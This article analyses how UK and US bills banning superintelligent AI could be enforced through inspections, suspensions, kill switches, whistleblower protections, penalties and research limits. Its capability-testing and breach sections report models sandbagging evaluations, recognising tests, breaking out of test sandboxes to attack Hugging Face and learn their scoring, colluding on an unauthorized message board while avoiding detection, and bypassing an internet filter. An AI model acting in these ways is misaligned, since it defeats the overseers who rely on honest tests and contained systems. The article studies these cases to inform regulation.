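A preservation notice would forbid a company to delete or change specified data or equipment. Officials would probably issue it before any order to stop work, because a company that expects a suspension has a reason to destroy evidence. They would need to word it carefully, since a notice that forbade all changes to a model could prevent the company from repairing it.

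A suspension notice could halt an activity or the use of particular machines. An emergency direction could do the same even if the company had obeyed every rule, which would be useful if its project unexpectedly produced a dangerous model.

The ordinary suspension power has fewer safeguards than the emergency power. An emergency direction lapses after six months unless the home secretary reviews it and gives Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension notice can last for any period the home secretary chooses, and the draft provides no appeal. A company could ask the High Court to review the decision, but judges would mainly consider whether it was lawful and rational, not whether the model was dangerous. Parliament could apply the six-month limit to both powers and let companies appeal to a tribunal with technical experts.

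#### The proposed kill switch

A cloud provider that only rents out chips might fall outside both powers. An emergency direction can go only to whoever developed or operates the AI system. If a developer ignored the direction, the home secretary could act against the provider only by arguing that the provider was itself likely to break the law.

Alex Sobel, the MP who presented the UK bill, has also proposed a more direct power through an amendment to the separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centers to shut down as a last resort in an AI security or operational emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

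Officials can shut down a data center without understanding the model inside or trusting its developer. But they would also cut off the data center's other customers, who might include hospitals and banks, and they couldn't reach copies of the model abroad. A company could also dispute whether the ban covers its system. The amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because "and" joins the conditions, the company could argue that a system dangerous only to Britain didn't qualify.

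A minister would have to know beforehand which essential services depended on each site. Sobel's main bill would help, since ControlAI's draft requires the home secretary to write emergency plans within six months of the law passing. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police and the continuity of essential services, and officials would have to rehearse them at least every six months.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

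The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires a warrant even for a routine inspection of a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses to let them in. But such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that the visit follows a neutral plan for choosing businesses.

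Inspectors can enter without a warrant if an industry is "closely regulated" and the inspection program meets the conditions the Court set in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

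A superintelligence ban would probably meet the first two conditions, because a developer with a few hours' warning could copy its weights elsewhere and delete its records. Congress could meet the third by writing clear limits into the law.

Courts might not treat AI as a closely regulated industry. In *Patel*, a case about hotel registers, the Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress has barely regulated AI, which would help a company trying to keep inspectors out. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court rejected the idea that only long-regulated industries could qualify, because a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could then never face warrantless inspections, however carefully Congress designed them. If AI developers needed charters and had to file plans, the government would have a good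 argument that the same reasoning applied to them.

Congress could avoid relying on that argument by making judges available at any hour to issue warrants. In an emergency, inspectors wouldn't have to wait for one. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that firefighters can enter a burning building without a warrant, and a model that was breaking into other computers might justify entry for the same reason.

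Officials could also order a developer to stop before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because mine owners could get a prompt review afterwards. A ban should offer the same prompt review, especially since officials are likely to be less certain in judging a model than a mine.

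British regulators can often enter businesses without a warrant, but the European Convention on Human Rights limits how they use this power. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that French competition inspectors had violated companies' rights by searching their offices without a judge's approval and with too few other safeguards. The UK bill would be safer from a similar challenge if it required a judge's approval for non-urgent visits.

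### What a capability test can miss

In a capability test, examiners give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and measure how often it succeeds. Success proves the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the examiners may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, showed in *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) that a model can deliberately underperform on a test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of a set of multiplication problems correctly. After it read a document stating that a score above 50 percent would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic, its accuracy fell to 34 percent. A regulator's test could create a similar incentive,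 since a high score might lead to an order to modify or delete the model.

A model can underperform only on tests if it can recognize when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13 percent of the conversations in its automated audits. That figure is a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

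The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so they can probably recognize tests more often. The July break-in suggests that some also try to find out how examiners grade them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

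Examiners can overcome some of this resistance by training a copy of the model to do its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. This may not work as well on a model that resists deliberately, but inspectors should have the legal right to try. The UK draft lets them "operate, test and interact with" a model, which might not cover changing its weights.

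Rare behavior is also hard to rule out. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, examiners need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a company runs a million tasks a day, the model would do it about 100 times a day.

The tests can cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic's models also reached the internet from environments run by outside evaluators, and a Meta model got online because someone had set up a test incorrectly. An inspectorate that tested models for hacking ability would need better isolation than these companies had.

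### How long it takes to notice a breach

Since inspectors can't watch every experiment, they would depend heavily on developers to notice trouble and report it. OpenAI was slow to do this in July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other services.

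Anthropic's breaches took much longer to become public. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A law that relied on companies to report incidents could leave officials uninformed for months.

METR found that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. An automatic alarm for unexpected communication might have caught them early, though CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* notes that they acted in ways that seemed designed to avoid detection.

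California's law on frontier developers gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline does little to speed up discovery. A national law could require developers to install alarms that alert the regulator and the company at the same time, and to keep logs where a model can't alter them. It could also give victims like Hugging Face a way to report directly to the regulator, since they may notice an attack first.

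These measures would work best against a model that attacks someone, because the victim could raise the alarm. If a model became much better at designing weapons but never left the laboratory, only tests, records or an employee could reveal the improvement.

### Whether a large run can be stopped

Stopping a training run is technically easy. While Meta was training the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by unexpected faults. After each one, its engineers could resume training from a saved copy of the weights. A developer can therefore obey an order to stop without losing much of its work.

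AI companies also paused some of their most important work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

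OpenAI stopped another training run in September after an agent got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company then promised to pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools, along with similar tests and everyday use.

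The August pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work, but they weaken the complaint by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office that the companies hadn't backed up their promises to stop. They also make it harder for a company to argue that a temporary stop would ruin it.

But the companies chose when to stop and planned to resume. A company that disagreed with an order to stop might delay, move its work abroad or continue in secret, so the regulator would need to check that it had complied. The regulator could use power readings from the data center to confirm that the chips had gone idle. It should also require the developer to declare every saved copy of the weights, because anyone with a copy and enough chips could continue the run elsewhere.

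The cost of leaving chips idle is small compared with the harm a ban is meant to prevent. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, idling 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day, or about $6.7 million for two weeks. The developer could lose much more if a rival released a better model during the pause. The government could make the pause fairer by compensating developers whose models turned out to be safe.

### Employees and companies that come forward

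Employees may know about a dangerous result before any inspector does, but they have a lot to lose by reporting it, because much of their pay can be in company shares. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had barred them from criticizing the company and put shares they had already earned at risk if they did. A ban should make such agreements unenforceable when someone contacts the regulator.

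The UK draft would require the home secretary to set up secure, anonymous channels for reporting to a law enforcement authority. Retaliating against whistleblowers would be a crime, and whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would get immunity. But the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, and the main crime of developing superintelligence is in Part 2. An engineer who reported an illegal project might therefore be immune from a charge of obstructing inspectors but not from a charge of helping to build the system. A court might read the immunity more broadly, but few engineers would want to rely on that.

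The offenses would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the home secretary would have six months to create the protections for whistleblowers. An employee could spend three months at risk of prosecution with no protected way to report the project. Parliament should delay the offenses or bring the protections forward.

American proposals also include whistleblower protections. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, combines them with safety rules for frontier developers that have more than $500 million in revenue. Such a law should protect people who report danger as well as those who report crimes. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News. A law that covered only reports of illegal conduct might not protect an employee who took the same warning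 to a regulator.

Companies also need a reason to report their own accidents. Under a ban, a developer that disclosed a break-in by its model would give prosecutors evidence that the model had improved at a precursor skill. The companies that published their incidents in 2026 might have kept quiet if their executives had faced prison.

The UK draft addresses this with a self-reporting scheme for accidental results. To qualify, a company would have to show that it had taken precautions set out in regulations, so it couldn't behave carelessly and then escape punishment by confessing. People could also reduce their liability by giving useful information about someone else's offense before they came under investigation. The US Justice Department offers similar leniency to members of price-fixing cartels, but it reserves immunity for the first company to come forward, so each member has a reason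 to confess before the others. The home secretary could adopt the same rule for joint AI projects.

### The people an inspectorate needs

All these powers depend on expert staff. An inspectorate would need engineers who can train a model to reveal hidden abilities, security specialists who can contain it during a test, and data center technicians who can tell whether a machine is really off. It would also need lawyers to obtain warrants and defend its orders in court.

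AI companies pay technical experts far more than governments usually do. Ordinary U.S. federal salaries top out a little below $200,000, while experienced AI researchers can earn several times as much. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a draft bill would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. It would also authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and licensed auditors.

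That would be enough to start a small inspectorate. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes about five people, with shifts and leave, so keeping two at each of ten sites would take 100. At $400,000 a year each, including equipment and travel, they would cost $40 million. The other $60 million could rent about 3,400 H100s for a year of testing, at $2 an hour each. But the center would also have to write standards and license auditors, so a ban would need a separate budget.

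The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Permanent inspectors would notice changes that an occasional visitor would miss, but they might become too friendly with the company or hope for a job there. The regulator could move them between companies every year or two and make them wait before joining a developer they had inspected.

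ControlAI's draft lets the home secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, so Britain could start with an existing body. The obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests frontier models. The institute has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. If its staff could also shut down projects, developers might share less with them informally, so the government could keep the institute's researchers separate from the officials who issue orders.

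## Setting penalties for companies and individuals

Inspectors can order a developer to stop, but the developer has little reason to obey unless the penalty for refusing is worse than the loss from stopping. Under both bills, individuals can go to prison and companies can lose property. The bills differ over whether a guilty company should be shut down and how much prosecutors must prove about what people knew.

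### What each bill would impose

| Penalty | US bill | ControlAI's draft of the UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Up to 20 years | Up to life |
| Fines | For the people responsible | For companies, up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the offense continues |
| The company itself | Loss of authorization, or dissolution | Survives |
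| Property | Possible forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets | Compulsory forfeiture and destruction of weights, data, code and hardware |

If the US bill sets no amounts of its own, the general federal limits on fines would apply. These are $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

The US penalties would also cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, according to Sanders and Casar. Courts are used to punishing attempts, but "circumvent" could be read to include work that stays within the limit. A prosecutor might apply it to a developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the limit. The law should state that work below a published limit is legal.

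The British fine has the same upper limit as fines under the Online Safety Act 2023. The regulator Ofcom can impose those fines by itself, but under ControlAI's draft, a court would have to convict the company first. The draft also bases the fine on the turnover of the "person" who committed the offense, which may not include its parent company. If it doesn't, a laboratory with £1 billion in turnover that belonged to a group with £300 billion would face a maximum of £100 million instead of £30 billion. Parliament could fix this by basing the fine on the whole group's turnover.

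The maximum prison sentence for lesser offenses is two years. These offenses include lying to officials, destroying records to hide information, obstructing an inspector, and ignoring an order to stop. A company that ignored an order could also face an unlimited fine, because English law sets no limit on fines in the Crown Court unless a statute provides one. The court could therefore fine a company more for disobeying the order than for building a superintelligence.

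The draft mistakenly attaches the fine for neglecting safety precautions to section 13(7), which requires the home secretary to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offense. British judges sometimes correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they are more reluctant to do so in criminal law, so Parliament should correct this one.

### The corporate death penalty

The US sponsors want companies that break the law to face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

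The charter here is the document, filed with a state, that creates a company, not the new department's charter for developers of advanced AI. Losing the state charter would bar a company from doing any business, while a company that lost only the department's charter could still sell advertising or cloud storage.

State courts can already dissolve companies. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers. The company then stops doing business, and its directors or a court-appointed receiver sell its property, pay its creditors and give the shareholders anything left. Federal judges can also dissolve businesses under the main law against organized crime, the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970.

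Dissolving an AI company could spread the danger. A receiver normally tries to get the best price for a company's property, and the model weights might be its most valuable asset. The government would have to seize and destroy any forbidden weights before the sale. The company's researchers would also be free to take their knowledge elsewhere, so a judge might need to ban its leaders from the industry.

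Dissolution would be especially hard to use against a company that does much more than develop AI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also runs Google Search, YouTube and Gmail. If a court dissolved Alphabet, billions of people could lose services unrelated to the crime. If it dissolved only the laboratory, Alphabet could start another one.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

To convict someone of an intentional crime, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to do what the law forbids. A defendant who takes an unjustified risk of doing it is reckless. A superintelligence ban needs to cover recklessness because a developer could build a forbidden system by accident. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it.

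According to Tom's Guide, the US bill would punish "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who act recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. The wording suggests that an ordinary engineer at an AI company might avoid prison for work that would send an amateur working at home to prison.

Other AI proposals are easier on developers. S. 321, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress (2025) to ban AI exports to China, would impose criminal penalties only on people who acted willfully, which generally means they knew they were breaking the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers even from civil liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol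 and a transparency report.

#### Recklessness in the UK draft

The UK draft defines recklessness more broadly than British criminal law usually does. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords overturned the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. It held that a defendant is reckless only if aware of the risk. Under the draft, a developer could be reckless without ever thinking about superintelligence, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have considered the risk and stopped.

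This is fairer to AI developers than it would have been to the boys, because the court would compare developers with other experts. It also prevents executives from avoiding liability by deliberately not asking questions. But a court considering extra precautions would have to ignore any meant to control a superintelligence rather than prevent one. A developer would get no credit at this stage for an excellent containment system, although the judge could consider it at sentencing.

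The draft presumes a substantial risk after a material improvement, and recklessness after a neglected precaution. When both presumptions apply, the prosecutor's job is much easier. A company that improved its model's hacking ability and forgot to filter some training data could therefore be guilty of an offense that carries a life sentence for individuals.

The draft lets a defendant rebut the presumption about precautions with contrary evidence, but it doesn't expressly allow this for the presumption about risk. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against defendants only within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake. Parliament should make both rebuttable. Congress would have less freedom to copy these presumptions, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge can't tell jurors to presume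 a defendant's intent. The prosecution must prove every element of a crime.

#### Employees and executives

The UK draft treats individuals as guilty of a company's offense if they are even partly responsible for it or take part in activities that contribute to it. To use the draft's defense, an individual has to show three things:

- They didn't intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offense.
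- They couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so.
- They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they weren't.

An electrician who wired a data center could probably show all this. An engineer who discovered a project's real purpose could not claim ignorance, even if the engineer objected and stayed another month to persuade colleagues to stop. The judge could consider the engineer's limited role at sentencing, but Parliament could also add a defense for employees who promptly report a project or try to stop it.

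A British court might also reduce the burden on defendants. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords thought that a man accused of a drug offense that carried a maximum sentence of life should only have to raise evidence of his innocence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. Reading the AI draft the same way would protect employees much better than its literal wording does.

A prosecutor must also show that an employee's state of mind counts as the company's. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American courts have been able to convict a company for what an employee did on its behalf in the course of the job. British courts traditionally required the guilt of a director or someone equally senior, which made large companies harder to convict. In 2023, Parliament made a senior manager's guilt enough for economic crimes, and the AI bill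 should expressly adopt the same rule.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is only partly right.

| US law | Conduct | Required state of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Helping to develop an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
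| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Having nuclear material or a reactor without a license | Willful | Up to 10 years, or life if meant to harm the United States or help another country |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Supporting a terrorist power's nuclear program | Willful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Developing a biological weapon | Knowing | Up to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 175c | Making or possessing smallpox virus | Knowing | 25 years to life |

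The 20-year maximum matches the penalty for supporting the nuclear program of a terrorist group or a state that sponsors terrorism. Someone who helps build an atomic bomb faces at least 25 years. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, their maximum is low by comparison.

But the sponsors would apply the same maximum to breaches of the pause, which covers many models that nobody thinks could destroy humanity. The closest nuclear offense is running a reactor without a license, which normally carries up to ten years in prison and requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. The US bill would therefore be more lenient toward people who build superintelligence than nuclear law is toward people who build nuclear weapons, but harsher than nuclear law toward people who only lack permission. Congress could solve this by setting a lower maximum for breaching the pause.

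The UK draft's maximum of life imprisonment matches British law, which allows the same sentence for developing nuclear or biological weapons.

Biological weapons law usually depends on purpose. A laboratory can keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not to use as a weapon. But under ControlAI's draft, developers couldn't defend themselves against a charge of intentional development by showing that they hoped to cure diseases or were following a voluntary safety code. The smallpox law is closer, because it forbids anyone to possess the virus without government authorization, whatever the purpose. However, a scientist can identify smallpox from its genes, while experts may disagree about whether a model is a superintelligence.

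### Fines in other AI laws

Penalties in existing AI laws are much lower. The table shows what the existing and proposed penalties would be for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue.

| Law or bill | Fine | Amount for this company |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $2.1 billion |
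| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least $365 million a year |
| ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | Up to 10 percent of turnover, plus a daily fine | $7 billion, plus $9.6 million a day |

The company earns $1 million in less than eight minutes, so California's fine is little more than a public reprimand. If a judge imposed the minimum fine in S. 2938, the testing bill before the U.S. Senate, the company would owe about half a percent of its annual revenue. That minimum would bankrupt a small company within weeks. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly, but it would have little effect on a company that hasn't started selling anything.

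AI laboratories can raise large sums before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, had raised $1 billion by that September without releasing a product. The fixed British maximum of £18 million, about $24 million, would have been 2.4 percent of that amount.

### Whether the fine would deter a rich company

Suppose the company with $70 billion in revenue illegally trains a model for 100 days. The British daily fine would add up to $959 million, bringing the maximum total penalty to nearly $8 billion. But if investors value the company at $1 trillion, a new model that raised its value by only 1 percent would be worth $10 billion to them.

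A company that cared only about money would compare its likely gains and losses, as the economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If it could keep the gain after paying the fine, it would go ahead whenever:

gain > chance of conviction × fine

A fine of $8 billion could never deter it from seeking a gain of $10 billion, even if conviction were certain. Forfeiture changes the calculation because a convicted company also loses the gain. It would then go ahead only if:

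chance of escaping × gain > chance of conviction × (fine + other property lost)

If the court also destroyed 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the company would lose another $3 billion.

| Expected gain | Chance of conviction needed to deter, fine alone | Chance needed with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 63% | 31% |
| $10 billion | Impossible | 48% |
| $100 billion | Impossible | 90% |

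The real chance of conviction might be too low. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because those companies' new auditors had strong reasons to look for old problems. At a one-third chance of conviction, the fine and forfeiture together would deter only violations worth less than about $5.5 billion to the violator. A large training run should be easier to detect than false accounts, if the government has a good register of chips.

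Rapid growth would weaken the fine further. The draft caps it at 10 percent of turnover in the business year before the offense. If the company's turnover had risen from $20 billion in that year to $70 billion in the year of the offense, the maximum fine would be $2 billion instead of $7 billion. Using the higher of the two years' turnover would prevent this reduction.

In these examples, forfeiture deters more than the fine does, but the draft doesn't protect innocent owners. The court must order the forfeiture of relevant hardware even if the offender rented it from a cloud provider that knew nothing about the crime, and must then order it destroyed unless investigators need it. A better rule would require that the weights be destroyed but let the court return rented chips to an innocent owner. In the United States, a company could also object that losing an entire data center for a small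 breach was excessive. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if grossly disproportionate to the offense.

### What research on corporate crime suggests

Research on ordinary crime suggests that a high chance of being caught deters people more than a long sentence does. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reached this conclusion and found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. If the same is true of superintelligence development, whether inspectors can find a hidden training run matters more than whether the penalty is 20 years or life.

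Evidence about companies is weaker. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 58 studies in *What Works?* (2016) and found that a single measure, such as punishing offenders, often had no clear effect. Regular inspections with advice to the industry seemed to work better, and a mixture of measures seemed to work best.

Inspections also reduced harm in an unusually good test, in which California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with similar ones that weren't inspected. The inspected businesses had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, with no detectable loss of jobs. However, the study could measure this effect because workplace accidents are common enough to count, whereas a ban on superintelligence has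 to prevent something that has never happened.

Personal liability can deter executives who are willing to let shareholders pay a fine. When Britain's Office of Fair Trading asked companies in 2007 what discouraged them from fixing prices, they ranked criminal penalties for individuals first and fines fourth. Companies may not act as they say in a survey, but the ranking fits executives' incentives, since a company can't serve a prison sentence for them.

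Personal liability also gives employees a reason to refuse illegal work. The UK draft gives more employees this reason than the US bill appears to, because its penalties extend beyond decision-makers. A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could become a witness. But threatening every engineer with a life sentence could make them afraid to come forward.

Executives' moral beliefs may limit the effect of any penalty. For *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Paternoster and Simpson asked business students about imagined corporate crimes. Students who thought a crime was seriously wrong mostly said they wouldn't commit it, whatever the penalty, while the threat of punishment mattered more to the others. Some AI developers think superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty, so they may feel no guilt about building it. The ban would then have to rely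 more on fear of punishment to stop them.

### When harsh penalties backfire

Critics could object that severe penalties would deter useful work, especially when the boundary of the crime is unclear. American research on dangerous germs offers a partial comparison. After Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, scientists still published papers about anthrax and Ebola, but Dias and colleagues estimated in a 2010 study that each paper cost two to five times as much research money as before. Some of this increase probably came from security requirements rather than fear of prison.

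Safety researchers may be the people most at risk of overdeterrence. To learn whether a model can hide its hacking ability, they sometimes have to train it to hack. Under the UK draft, that work could look like an illegal improvement in a precursor skill. A license for supervised safety research would protect them better than a promise that prosecutors will be sensible.

Penalties can also be so harsh that prosecutors won't use them. After Arthur Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice in 2002, it gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. In 2012 the Justice Department let the bank HSBC pay $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution for failing to stop money laundering. Congressional investigators later found that senior officials had rejected a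 recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

A government might similarly hesitate to dissolve an AI company whose models ran hospitals and banks. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found that no public company convicted between 2001 and 2010 had failed because of its conviction. This weakens the argument against prosecuting companies, but it doesn't apply to a law that would dissolve them on purpose. Prosecutors would be more likely to use the US bill if judges could choose a lesser penalty, such as selling the AI division or putting the company under a court-appointed monitor.

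Even a penalty prosecutors are willing to use may not deter a developer who expects superintelligence to make the company all-powerful before any trial. The main offense is therefore most useful when prosecutors can charge people for earlier steps, such as planning a forbidden project or ignoring an order to stop.

### Court orders before a crime

A civil order can stop a project before prosecutors are ready to charge anyone. Officials usually have to show only that their case is more likely than not to be right, and they don't need to prove intent. The UK draft lets ministers suspend work themselves, but a judge's order would be more independent and could carry stronger penalties.

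Under 18 U.S.C. 177, the U.S. government can already ask a judge to forbid someone to prepare a biological weapon. Under 18 U.S.C. 176, officials can get a warrant to seize dangerous germs before any conviction, and in an emergency they can seize and destroy the germs without a warrant. Congress could adapt these powers for model weights, but judges would have to act carefully because a mistaken order to destroy the only copy could not be undone. Officials could keep an encrypted copy offline until the owner had a hearing.

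Britain could use serious crime prevention orders, which the High Court can make under the Serious Crime Act 2007. These orders can restrict someone's work, property and finances for up to five years, and anyone who disobeys one can go to prison for up to five years. They apply mainly to a list of serious offenses, so Parliament could add the AI offenses to that list.

Escalating fines could make a company obey quickly. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day, and the city gave in as the fine approached $1 million a day. If a judge fined an AI company $1 million on the first day and doubled the fine each day, the total would pass $8 billion on the thirteenth day. That is more than the British maximum for all 100 days.

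The judge in Yonkers also fined the council members who had voted against the plan. In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that he should have waited to see whether fining the city was enough. A court enforcing an AI ban might likewise have to try fining the company before it fined the directors. Congress could prevent a delay of days by authorizing immediate orders against the executives who control the machines.

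American courts treat fines meant to force a company to obey a court order as civil only if the company can avoid further payments by obeying. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned $52 million in fines against a union because they punished past disobedience and had been imposed without a jury trial. An order to an AI company should therefore name the specific machines to switch off, and the fines should stop growing as soon as an inspector confirms that those machines are off.

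## Restricting research on algorithms

Some drafters want to restrict research into better ways to design and train AI models, because a court can't make researchers forget a more efficient method, even though it can order a company to switch off its machines. If someone discovers how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, anyone who learns the method can do it, including people with too few machines for officials to find.

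### Why some drafters want to limit research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they expect limits on hardware to fail without it. As training methods steadily improved, officials would eventually have to monitor home computers, and a sudden discovery could make that necessary without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training about 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI, such as one modeled on the brain, might need so few chips that limits on hardware would hardly affect it.

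Critics doubt that any government can contain this knowledge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are infeasible because so many people already know how to build it. They favor preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse. A ban would also stop useful work, since a method that halves the cost of training a dangerous model may also halve the cost of training a model that reads X-rays. Officials who question scientists about their ideas could misuse what they learn.

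Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow enough to do almost no harm outside AI, though they accept that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it. The need for such rules depends partly on whether researchers can make progress without large experiments, because a limit on chips already slows research that requires them.

### How much computing the research needs

AI companies spend heavily on experiments. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. It estimated that most of this went to research and development, and that only a minority of the research computing went to the final training runs of released models. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if small ones worked equally well.

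Some discoveries require many experiments. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed an earlier model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Other methods give their full benefit only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the transformer with an older design.

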